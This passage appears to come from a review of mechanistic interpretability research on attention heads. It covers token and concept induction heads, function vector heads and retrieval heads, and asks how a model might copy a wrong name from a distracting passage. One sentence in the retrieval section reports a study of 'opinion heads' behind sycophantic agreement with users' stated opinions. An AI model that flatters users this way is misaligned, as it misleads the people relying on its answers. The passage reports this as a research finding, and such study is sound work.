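Some heads do both kinds of copying. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score, but it also attends to the ends of words, including "ane" in "windowpane". Head 13.23 is a strong concept head, yet about 0.20 of its weighted attention goes to the next token in the random-token test. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a concept. If such a head attended to the sentence about the Halden café, it could contribute to the wrong answer by copying either tokens or concepts, and disabling it would damage both kinds of copying.

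### How the heads develop during training

OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b come with checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, so Feucht and colleagues could follow individual heads' scores over time. In OLMo, some heads that became top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that concept heads may develop from token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

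If a concept head does develop this way, it might keep matching repeated tokens but start copying whole words instead of single tokens. The checkpoints do not show whether this happens, because all the scores came from prompts with exact repeats.

Strong verbatim copying may not be necessary for concept heads to appear. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* examines models trained with HAPAX, a method that removes the training signal from tokens a model could predict by repeating an earlier sequence. Concept heads still developed in these models.

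### Moving a word between translations

The copying scores show that a concept head carries information that helps with the second token of a name, but that information could be the name's spelling or its meaning. To find out which, Feucht and colleagues moved the heads' outputs between translation prompts in different languages. Each prompt, taken from work by Clément Dumas and colleagues, gives five example word pairs and then a new word to translate.

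One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the Spanish word "niño" (child), and another for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. Feucht and colleagues ran the first prompt and saved the outputs of the top concept heads at its last token. They then ran the second prompt and replaced the same heads' outputs at its last token with the saved ones. They repeated this replacement at each new token while the model generated ten tokens.

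There are several things the model could do next:

- It could ignore the patch and translate the Japanese word into Chinese.
- It could write "bambino", the Italian word for "child", if the heads carried the finished answer.
- It could write the Chinese word for "child", if the heads carried the meaning and the rest of the model supplied the language.

The model often did the last of these. The effect was strongest when about 80 heads were patched, or 8% of the heads in Llama-2-7b. Disabling about the same number of concept heads also best separated translation from verbatim copying. With 80 heads patched, the model wrote the patched word in Chinese almost 40% of the time, which Feucht describes as close to its normal accuracy at translating Japanese into Chinese.

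The scoring was fairly lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or formed part of it, and there could be several acceptable translations. Even so, a head that carried only the spelling of "niño" would help little in writing Chinese. This result is much better evidence of copying by meaning than the second-token score, because the copied word and the written word share no letters.

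Feucht and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with two other sets of languages: French–English into German–Russian, and Russian–Spanish into English–Japanese. They conclude that the heads carry representations of meaning that are not tied to one language. These representations could still favour one language over others. Feucht and colleagues cite Lisa Schut and others, who argue that models may represent some concepts with a bias towards English.

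In a prompt with several passages, heads of this kind would let a model take an answer from one passage and express it in other words or in another language. The patch does not show how the heads would select that passage, because a head's output is already the result of its attention. When Feucht and colleagues moved the output for "child" into the Japanese prompt, the heads had already located the word and did not have to find anything in the new prompt.

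### Function vector heads

To translate a word, a model has to determine which word to write and which language to write it in. Information about the language seems to come largely from *function vector heads*, which Eric Todd and colleagues identified in 2024. The outputs of these heads represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. For instance, if researchers insert the outputs from a prompt with pairs of opposites into an unrelated text, the model can start to produce opposites.

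Feucht and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with function vector heads. When they patched these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads had changed the concept but not the output language.

This result depended on the languages. Patching function vector heads from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not make the model write Italian. Patching concept heads worked least well on the French–English and German–Russian prompts, where patching function vector heads worked best. Feucht and colleagues note this reversal but do not explain it. The two kinds of head therefore differ clearly in the best examples, but the difference may not be equally strong for every pair of languages.

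Concept heads and function vector heads also overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also the strongest function vector head by a large margin. This head (14.1 in Llama-2-7b) therefore seems to be involved in representing tasks as well as copying concepts. Across all heads, the two scores were positively but weakly correlated in every model.

Feucht and colleagues cite Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which found that function vector heads matter more than token induction heads when a model learns a task from examples. They suggest that verbatim copying is not much use in tasks where the answer differs from the examples.

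The distinction also matters when a model answers a question about a set of documents. If it gives the wrong person's name for the designer of the Halden bridge, it has identified the task correctly and only the name is wrong. Disabling function vector heads might stop the model from giving that name, but only because it no longer processes the prompt as a request for a designer.

### Word arithmetic

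Feucht and colleagues tested what the heads extract from a word when no copying takes place. They applied the concept lens to "inals", the last token of "cardinals", in different sentences and converted the results into words. The same token produced words about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the sentence. The heads therefore extract a word's meaning in context.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* applies the lens to arithmetic on word representations. In older language models, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to "queen". This works less well with the internal states of Llama-2-7b, possibly because they hold more than a word's meaning. The state at the last token of "boat", for example, also holds information about the word's spelling, grammar and sound.

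The test used groups of word pairs, such as capitals and countries. The model read each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and the vector $w$ for a word was the hidden state at its last token. With $L$ as the lens, the calculation for one pair of cities was:

$$L w_{\text{Athens}} - L w_{\text{Greece}} + L w_{\text{China}}$$

The answer counted as correct if $L w_{\text{Beijing}}$ was closer to the result than the vector of any other word in the task. The arithmetic was 80% accurate with the concept lens, compared with 47% with the raw hidden states. On capital cities, it did as well as the model did when prompted with five examples and answering normally.

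The token lens was better where the change affected a word's form, as in "code" and "coding". Both lenses worked for making a noun plural, which changes the meaning and also adds an "s". Only the token lens worked for verbs, as in "search" and "searches", where the change is mostly grammatical. Comparatives and superlatives such as "bigger" and "greatest" were exceptions, as neither lens clearly beat a lens made from every head in the model.

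These results support the view that the two kinds of head copy different information, using a test that does not involve repeated text. The paper's title calls the lens a "subspace", which strictly means that it would use only some of the 4,096 dimensions of the model's hidden states, but the sum of 80 heads uses all of them. When the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions, accuracy stayed about the same. Feucht notes that it might have improved if the other directions contained only irrelevant information. The lens may therefore emphasise meaning without isolating it completely.

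### The repeated text before the name

In every prompt used to compute the copying scores, the same random tokens come before the name both times, so a concept head can score highly by exact matching alone. The scores don't measure whether the head could still find the name if the text before it were paraphrased.

The same limit applies to the attention scores, which measure attention from the end of the same repeated string. Attention to the last token of a name shows which part of the name a head attends to, but not how it found the name. The corrupted prompt does not help either, because it removes both the name and the repeated string. Each prompt also has only one earlier name, so none tests whether a head favors a passage with the right wording or one with the right meaning.

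The translation prompts are some evidence that these heads can do more than match exact text. At the end of the Spanish–Italian prompt, the model has just read "Italiano:", which appeared five times before, each time followed by an Italian word. A head that relied on the longest exact match would copy one of those five words. Instead, the concept heads together carried the meaning of the new Spanish word. They may have found that word by its position rather than by exact text or meaning, since the word to translate is always the latest item in a regular list.

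Other evidence is mixed. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines how heads in Llama-2-7b that Feucht and colleagues had identified as important for induction respond to sentences that repeat a country's name. The heads were most active when the repeated phrase had the same form in both sentences, and they were sensitive to the order of the names. Since "Germany or France" means the same as "France or Germany", this suggests that these heads respond to wording. But Oskin reports a minority of cases in which heads copied correctly from a place that usually shared no preceding token with the current text.

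A small change to the original test would show whether a head that copies whole words depends on exact wording. The clean prompt could say "The river crossing at Halden follows plans drawn up by", followed by a familiar name, and then "The Halden bridge was designed by", followed by the first token of that name. If the head's concept copying score stayed high, the head would not need repeated text, but if the score fell to almost zero, it would. Adding the sentence about Moss, with a different name, would then show whether the head distinguishes the two bridges or attends to any place where a designer's name comes next.

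## Disabling heads: when verbatim copying turns into paraphrase

Feucht and colleagues tested their two rankings by disabling the top heads in each and asking the model to copy or translate lists of words. If token heads and concept heads form separate routes, disabling one kind should damage only the tasks that the other kind cannot do.

### The vocabulary lists

Each prompt contains a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with counterparts for the first nine. In one prompt, the French list ends with "10. saumons". The English list below it stops after "10.", where the model should write "salmon". The task has several versions:

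- *Translation*: the first list is in one of five languages and the second is in English.
- *Synonyms and antonyms*: the second list gives a word with a similar or opposite meaning.
- *Capitalisation*: the second list repeats the English words in capitals or with a capital first letter.
- *English copying*: both lists contain the same English words.
- *Nonsense copying*: both lists contain the same random tokens, such as "ercase".

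Feucht and colleagues ran 1,024 prompts for each task and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. They left out pairs of words that begin with the same token, such as French and English words with the same spelling, because a head could have gotten those translation answers right just by copying a token from the French list.

To disable the top $k$ heads in a ranking, they replaced each head's output at every position with the head's average output over 1,024 random documents. This keeps what the head contributes regardless of the text but removes information specific to the prompt, such as the tenth word being "saumons".

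### What each kind of head contributes

In Llama-2-7b, the two lesions damaged different tasks:

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops quickly | Little change |
| Nonsense copying | Little change | Accuracy drops quickly |
| English copying | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalisation | Little change | Little change |

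The opposite effects on translation and nonsense copying are the main evidence for two routes. If translation were just a harder task that any damage would impair, disabling token heads should have reduced its accuracy too. However, Feucht and colleagues report results as a share of the intact model's accuracy, and the intact Llama-2-7b was already poor at synonyms. The finding that synonyms survive the loss of token heads is therefore based on fewer correct answers than the finding for translation.

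English copying survived both lesions, presumably because either kind of head can do it. Alternatively, each lesion may have missed some heads of the kind it targeted. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports such redundancy for a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Five identified induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the benefit the model got from the repeat, and heads that did almost nothing individually supplied much of the rest. In Llama-2-7b, any remaining token heads cannot have been very effective, since nonsense copying collapsed. Disabling both kinds of head together would show whether anything else supports English copying.

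A fall in accuracy alone also doesn't show what a head contributed. When Feucht and colleagues disabled function vector heads, which represent the task, translation accuracy fell just as it did when they disabled concept heads. The kind of mistake can distinguish the two kinds of head. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports the effects of disabling 1% of the heads in Gemma 3 12B during English-to-French translation. Without its "translation heads", the model still wrote French but left out or changed some of the meaning, whereas disabling its "language heads" made it mix French with English and other languages.

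Translation heads may also have wider uses. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), disabling the ten most important translation heads for a language also reduced performance on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether sentences were acceptable. Some of the damage from disabling concept heads could likewise come from poorer language processing in general. Llama-2-7b could still copy and capitalise with its concept heads disabled, but this is only partial evidence against that explanation, because those tasks require little understanding.

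### Differences between models and word lengths

Disabling concept heads hurt performance on the semantic tasks much more than on the surface tasks in all four models, but the separation was less clear in some models than in Llama-2-7b. In Llama-3-8b, capitalisation seemed to depend on both token and concept heads. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also reduced nonsense copying, probably because its rankings of token and concept heads overlap more.

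Pythia-6.9b is the clearest exception. Disabling its token heads damaged its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, while its performance on English copying and capitalisation stayed relatively high. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two kinds of induction may be partly fused because Pythia trained on far less text than the other models. More training does not seem to guarantee a clean separation, though, since Llama-3-8b trained on the most text and still used both kinds of head for capitalisation.

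The effect of disabling heads also depends on how many tokens a word has. Feucht and colleagues repeated some of the tasks in Llama-2-7b with 256 prompts each, keeping the number of tokens per word fixed. Disabling concept heads did less damage to translation when the French words were single tokens, which suggests that token heads can help with such words. The separation between token heads and concept heads was clearer for words of two or three tokens. An experiment on misleading passages would therefore be easier to interpret if the competing answers were long names rather than short common words.

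### Copying a sentence without token heads

When Feucht and colleagues disabled token heads and asked a model to copy whole sentences, its copying turned into paraphrase. They compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a reader can reach the meaning of a word but not its letters. In 1966, the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient with the condition who read "canary" aloud as "parrot" after a brain injury.

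The prompt contained a sentence twice, to encourage copying, and the model then wrote the sentence again. With 32 token heads disabled, about 3% of all its attention heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased the sentence. It replaced "in many cases" with "many times", moved "from his fiery orb" earlier and left out "not without pleasure", but kept the unusual word "opalescent". In a similar test with computer code, Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

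Other paraphrases were less faithful. In the original, the narrator had reread his own comments on a poet's lines, but OLMo-2-7b wrote "read his lines again", which changes what he read. Pythia-6.9b added that the narrator agreed with his own comments. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only 16 of Pythia's heads and gave it more of the sentence to start with, it copied almost every word. On the Python test, only Llama-3-8b produced code equivalent to the original.

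These outputs are illustrations, as Feucht and colleagues do not measure how often a model paraphrases or how much meaning it keeps. They chose 32 heads because disabling that many showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether. The examples make it plausible that heads outside the token ranking can carry most of a sentence's content, but a model that depends on them may also change details that matter in a factual answer.

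The models also had trouble copying a whole vocabulary list in this condition. Llama-3-8b wrote the ten words in order but left out the numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote new sentences with some of the words in them, while OLMo and Pythia copied none of the words. English copying had stayed high in the main experiment, perhaps because those prompts already supplied nine words of the second list and the number of the tenth, so the model only had to continue a pattern.

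### How the model finds the tenth word

The numbers in the lists make it hard to tell whether a concept head works by wording or by meaning. When the translation prompt ends in "10.", the text contains exactly one earlier "10.", right before the word to translate. A concept head could find "saumons" by matching the number literally and then copy the whole word's meaning.

The literal cue is even longer in the two copying tasks, because the ninth word is also the same in both lists. Before the last item, "9. manner 10." has appeared twice in an English copying prompt, but the French and English lists in a translation prompt share only the numbers. The tasks therefore differ in how much text can be matched as well as in what the model has to copy.

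Llama-2-7b could still translate with its strongest token heads disabled, so its concept heads don't need those heads to find the right word. They find it themselves or with the help of other heads, perhaps using the number, the position in the list or the order of the words. Meaning is a less likely cue here, because "10." gives no clue that the word names a fish.

Llama-3-8b's list without numbers suggests that the copied numbers are not always needed to keep the words in order. But each word it wrote exactly repeated a word in the earlier list, so it could have found the next word by matching the one it had just written to that list.

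The paraphrased sentence is a slightly better sign of flexible matching. Llama-2-7b wrote "borrowing" after "many times", while in the original it follows "caught myself". The word "times" does not occur in the original, so a head that matched only the last token would have had no match there. But the model had written "caught myself" just before "many times", so a head that compared several tokens could still have matched that phrase literally, despite the gap.

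The type of error would also be informative, but first-token accuracy doesn't distinguish between errors. If a model without concept heads translated the ninth word instead of the tenth, it would have lost the ability to find the right place. If it wrote the tenth word in French, it would have found the place but failed to carry over the meaning in a usable form.

A more direct test would damage the matching step itself by disabling previous-token heads, which the classic induction circuit depends on. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the effect of disabling eight or nine of these heads on the repetition of random sequences:

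| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The models were already bad at this task, and in OLMoE disabling random heads did most of the same damage, so the numbers are only modest evidence. The same experiment could still be useful in a model that translates the vocabulary lists well. If that model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, concept heads would probably not depend on the literal token before a word. If it could do neither, the result would be harder to interpret, because previous-token heads may also help the model assemble a word from its pieces.

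### Other studies that disable induction heads

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that disabling heads with high prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, close to random guessing. On ordinary language tasks, with these heads disabled, the models did little better with examples in the prompt than without them. This seems to conflict with the vocabulary-list results, where Llama-2-7b could still find synonyms and translations without its token-level induction heads.

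The choice of heads may explain some of the conflict. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. At first, disabling induction heads hurt performance more than disabling random heads. But function vector heads also tend to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so trying to disable one kind can also disable some of the other.

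Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads now did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, disabling either kind of head had a similar effect.

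This agrees with the finding that token heads contribute little when the answer differs from the text in the prompt. It does not test concept heads separately, because Yin and Steinhardt did not rank them. In Llama-2-7b, one of the models they studied, the strongest function vector head is also the strongest concept head, so disabling function vector heads there would have disabled at least some of the concept heads too.

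The results also depend on the measure. Olsson and colleagues measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The measure can give odd results when researchers disable heads. Olsson and colleagues found that disabling most non-induction heads appeared to *increase* learning from context, because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction benefits more from earlier text.

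*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) includes a task that depends on meaning. Llama-3.1-8B had to learn from ten examples to put pairs of a fruit and an animal, such as "grape shark", in one class and pairs from other categories in another. Disabling three or more induction heads reduced recall by 53% to 63% on category patterns like this one and by 75% to 77% on letter patterns such as "XHXH".

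Doan and colleagues chose the heads by testing them on repeated random tokens, so heads that pass a test of literal copying may also help a model recognise a category. But two other explanations are possible. Disabling more heads broke the model's outputs, so some of the loss may reflect general damage. They also did not exclude function vector heads from the heads they disabled, and those would be useful for learning what the classes are.

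Larger models may have more ways to compensate for disabled induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled every induction head they had identified while the models predicted artificial sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but stayed above chance in one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

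### From damaged copying to misleading passages

In the vocabulary lists, the other nine words compete with the tenth, but the numbering makes them easy to rule out, so they are not distractors in the relevant sense. Given the Halden passages, a model without token heads could paraphrase and still take "Moe" from the wrong passage.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* comes closer to a case in which copying can mislead. It compares an ordinary model of 1 billion parameters with one trained by the HAPAX method, which weakens verbatim copying. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower. Both models then did 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with five worked examples in each prompt. In one condition, the correct answer could also appear as the answer to one of the examples. In the other, it never did, so every answer available for copying was wrong:

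| Model | Correct answer may appear in the examples | Correct answer never appears |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| HAPAX training | 19.5% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model did worse when the examples offered only wrong answers, while the HAPAX model did slightly better. This suggests that verbatim copying can lead a model to repeat an unsuitable answer from its prompt. But where the difference was statistically significant, the HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on nearly all the tasks that required extracting an answer from the prompt. In a system that answers from retrieved passages, weaker copying could therefore prevent some wrong answers but also lose some right ones. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, and HAPAX changes the whole course of training, so the difference may not come from token heads alone.

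Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied prompts that contain a competing sentence. One prompt introduces a technician who uses the pronoun "they", then a customer who uses "she", and then returns to the technician. The model has to choose the next pronoun. Trinley and colleagues cite earlier work in which one sentence about a second person reduced accuracy by 34%, although people make almost no errors on the task.

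Their analysis of attention heads also points to two routes. In this example, a localised concept-level route would retrieve the technician and the pronoun "they" as a unit, while a token-level route spread across more of the model would repeat the most recent pronoun, "she". The concept-level route can also produce errors, because models appear to use it when they choose a pronoun based on an occupation's stereotype.

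The distractor in this task is recent but does not repeat the wording of the final sentence. The exact word "technician" occurs in the sentence with the right pronoun, so a head that matched on that word would favour the right answer. The token-level route instead favours the customer's pronoun. If Trinley and colleagues have identified the routes correctly, heads can copy exact tokens from a passage that does not share the question's words. But each of these pronouns is usually a single token, and Feucht and colleagues found the two kinds of copying hardest to tell apart in that case.

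## Recording attention: which earlier passage the heads choose

In the Halden prompt, the word "by" comes before all three names, so a head that copies whatever followed an earlier "by" could copy any of them. Researchers can see which name the head attends to by recording its attention weights as the model runs. Much of this research concerns retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant part of a long text while the model copies from it.

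### Retrieval heads and the copy score

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. The test hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" and recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather.

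As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token occurs in the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on it there. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this way and $k$ is the needle, then

$$\text{RetrievalScore}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In open models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Chat training and training on longer texts hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads.

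When they masked (disabled) the top 20 retrieval heads, a long-context version of Llama-2-7B scored 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. Masking more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought the score below 50.

The heads also mattered for questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have answered from its training. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 was between 55 and 57 when they masked random heads or none, but fell to 47.5 when they masked 50 retrieval heads and to 32.3 when they masked 100.

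When the model invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the text. When an unmasked model took irrelevant material from the haystack, the heads attended to the wrong section. This second error resembles copying from a distractor, but Wu and colleagues do not report what the wrong sections had in common with the question.

The needle test cannot show whether heads match by wording or by meaning, because the question repeats most of the needle's opening and nothing else in the haystack is about the same subject.

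### Retrieval that the copy score misses

The copy score credits a head only when its largest attention weight falls on the exact token that the model writes. If a passage mentions a "panini" and the model answers "sandwich", a head that copied the meaning gets no credit. A head also gets no credit if its largest weight falls on the first token of the text, even if most of its remaining attention is on the needle.

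Still, the heads that Wu and colleagues found seem to do more than copy tokens. In one example, a model was asked to paraphrase a sentence about the clear waters of "Virelia's Crescent Lake". The model produced a recognisable paraphrase with 100 random heads masked, but wrote about a cascade at "Vire's Crest" with 100 retrieval heads masked. By contrast, the models that Feucht and colleagues tested could still paraphrase with 32 token heads disabled. The copy score may therefore select some heads that carry meaning as well as heads that carry tokens. However, a few examples are not much evidence, and masking 100 heads removes a large part of a model.

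*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer even when the user describes that answer without using any of its tokens. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads were in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them. If the two scores were unrelated, about 2.6 heads would be in both groups by chance, so the model has few heads that closely fit the textbook definition of an induction head.

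### Query-focused retrieval heads

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, proposed a score that does not depend on the tokens the model writes. It measures how much attention the question pays to the documents that contain the answer:

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{t_q \in q} \sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

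Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the set of relevant documents, and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from a question token to a document token. The formula adds up each question token's attention to the relevant documents, then averages over the question tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the artificial needles with realistic questions. They chose one set of heads using 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests whether a model can find information in long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 heads chosen this way were also among the top 32 by the copy score. Masking these 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, whereas masking the 32 original retrieval heads, ranked by the copy score, hurt performance much less. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the difference was clear with 16 heads masked but smaller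 with 32.

They then used the heads for search, ranking passages by the attention each received from the question. To correct for passages that attract attention regardless of the question, they subtracted the attention each passage received when the question was "N/A". The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different sets of heads. Recall is the share of the relevant passages that rank in the top five, and BEIR is a collection of search tasks on many subjects.

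| Heads used for ranking | LongMemEval recall | BEIR ranking score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 37.5 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 42.8 |
| 16 original retrieval heads | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6 | 47.5 |

Part of this gain over the original heads comes from the new score and part from the more realistic questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new score to the old needle test, the resulting heads reached 83.4 on LongMemEval and 46.8 on BEIR, so the score accounts for about half of the gain on LongMemEval and most of it on BEIR. Giving the model only the top-ranked passages instead of the full text also improved its answers by over 10% on LongMemEval and on a test of claims about whole books.

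These heads do more than count shared words. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, had a recall of only 57.5 on LongMemEval. But the query-focused score does not show that the heads match by meaning. It includes attention from "Halden" in the question to "Halden" in a passage, so a head that links repeated words could also score well.

The query-focused score also doesn't measure how much attention goes to the wrong passages. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) proves that a head can attend more to the right document than another head and still be worse at telling it apart from the others. Suppose one head puts 40% of its attention on Solberg's passage and 50% on the café sentence, while another puts 30% on Solberg's and 5% on the café sentence. The query-focused score ranks the first head higher,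 even though that head attends more to the wrong name. The paper's contrastive score accounts for attention to irrelevant documents, so it is better suited to research on distractors.

### Heads that change from token to token

Both scores average over many texts, so they can miss heads that matter only at certain moments. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copy score separately to each token a model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 13 heads on average copied from the needle at any one step, but 238 heads did so at some point. The sets of heads at consecutive steps had a Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.28. Two sets of 13 heads with this similarity would share about six heads.

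To test whether the momentary heads mattered, Lin and colleagues ran each step twice, first to find which heads were copying and then with those heads masked. Masking these heads hurt performance far more than masking the same number of heads with the best average scores. Accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to zero as they masked up to 20 momentary heads. Some of the heads with the best average scores started copying in their place, but they did not make up for the loss.

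The comparison somewhat favours the step-by-step method, because that method selects heads that have just attended to the token the model needs. Its advantage was less consistent in a practical test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict which heads would retrieve at each step, then let the model see only the text around the places those heads attended to. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 45.6% of questions exactly right with the predicted heads and 39.8% with a fixed set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did better with the fixed set, at 42.8% compared with 38.4%, and the other three models gained less than two percentage points from the predicted heads.

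When a name has several tokens, different heads may therefore be involved in writing "An", "ton" and "Moe". A ranking based on averages could include the heads that complete the name but leave out those that led the model to the café sentence.

### A census of attention in four novels

The researcher chooses the target in a needle test, but ordinary text has many places that partly resemble the current one. In a single-author preprint, Oskin recorded how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B distributed their attention over these places in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels.

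Most attention was unrelated to copying from far back. About 60% fell on "sinks", mainly the start of the text, where heads attend when they have nothing to retrieve. Of the rest, about half stayed within the nearest 64 tokens. Only 1.7% went to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token, the classic induction target. Most heads mixed several functions, and the median head's most common function accounted for only 23% of its non-sink attention.

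To test whether longer repeats attract more attention, Oskin calculated a "lift" for each position. This is the attention on that position divided by the head's average attention at the same distance, so a lift of 1 means no preference. Oskin counted match length the same way as aligned tokens in the toy calculation, so "An" would follow a four-token match and "Ing" a one-token match.

| Heads in Mistral-7B | One-token match | Two-token match | Three or more |
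|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All heads, weighted by attention | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Head 18.0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Head 20.6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Head 22.29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Attention therefore rises with the length of the match, as the theory of induction on Markov chains predicts. Of the 107 heads that responded to repeats (a lift of at least 3 for a single matching token), 101 had a lift at least 50% higher for longer matches.

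Averaged over all heads, most of the increase comes from the second matching token, which multiplies the lift by about 2.2. Going to three or more multiplies it by only another 1.2. The toy calculation counted every extra token equally, which gave the café sentence 20 times as much weight as Solberg's passage. Based on the average lifts in Mistral-7B, a match of three or more tokens would get only about 2.7 times as much attention as a one-token match, or about 7 times as much for head 18.0. These are averages over ordinary prose, where many long repeats are common phrases such as "out of the", so a repeat of unusual words might have a stronger effect.

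### When the longest match loses

Oskin also looked for heads whose choice of an earlier place helps to predict what Mistral-7B will write next. He found 16 such "reader heads" using one half of the novels, and 13 of them again using the other half. Most earlier occurrences of a word like "the" are useless for predicting the next word, so the question is how these heads find a useful one.

In the test, one rule picked the earlier occurrence of the current token that the reader heads attended to and predicted the token that came after it. Other rules picked an occurrence without using attention. Oskin added each rule to a simple predictor based on word counts and measured how much more often the combination agreed with Mistral's top prediction. Using the reader heads' choice raised agreement by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for the latest occurrence and 0.3 to 0.5 for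 a random one.

Choosing the occurrence with the longest match before it worked better than choosing the latest occurrence, but it captured only a little over half of the reader heads' gain. Matching classes of similar words instead of exact words did no better, nor did comparing the previous eight tokens with a learned measure of similarity. The reader heads must therefore use information that these rules don't.

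The reader heads and the longest-match rule chose the same occurrence about half the time. In roughly a tenth of the cases where the reader-head rule made a prediction, it was right and the longest-match rule was wrong. In 78% to 80% of these cases, the occurrence the heads chose matched the current text for only one token, the current one. For instance, after "to pay the", the heads attended to "to tell the coach", which came shortly before in the same scene. "Pay" and "tell" differ, so the literal match covers only "the".

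This is consistent with the finding about longer matches. The lifts describe an average preference for longer repeats, and a head can have that preference while also responding to what the text is about, as in the toy calculation. When no earlier place repeats more than a word or two, the matches differ little in length, so the subject can determine where the head attends. At the end of the Halden prompt, a head of this kind might attend to "by" in Solberg's passage because that passage is about the same bridge, even though the café sentence has the longer match.

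The figure of 78% to 80% is weaker evidence than it seems, because when the heads and the rule choose different occurrences, the heads' choice will usually have the shorter match. Oskin acknowledges this but did not measure how many of all the available occurrences shared no preceding token. For a common word like "the", most of them could well share none. The comparison of the rules' overall gains is better evidence because it also counts the cases where the heads were wrong.

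The comparison was also limited to earlier occurrences of the current token. All three Halden passages have "by" before the name, so they would all be candidates. If the answer passage ended with "plans from Ingrid Solberg", it would not be a candidate, and the analysis would miss a head that found her name by meaning alone. The results suggest that heads choose among literal matches partly by content, but not that they can work without a literal match. Oskin's tests with codes planted much further back suggest that heads usually need a shared word at long range.

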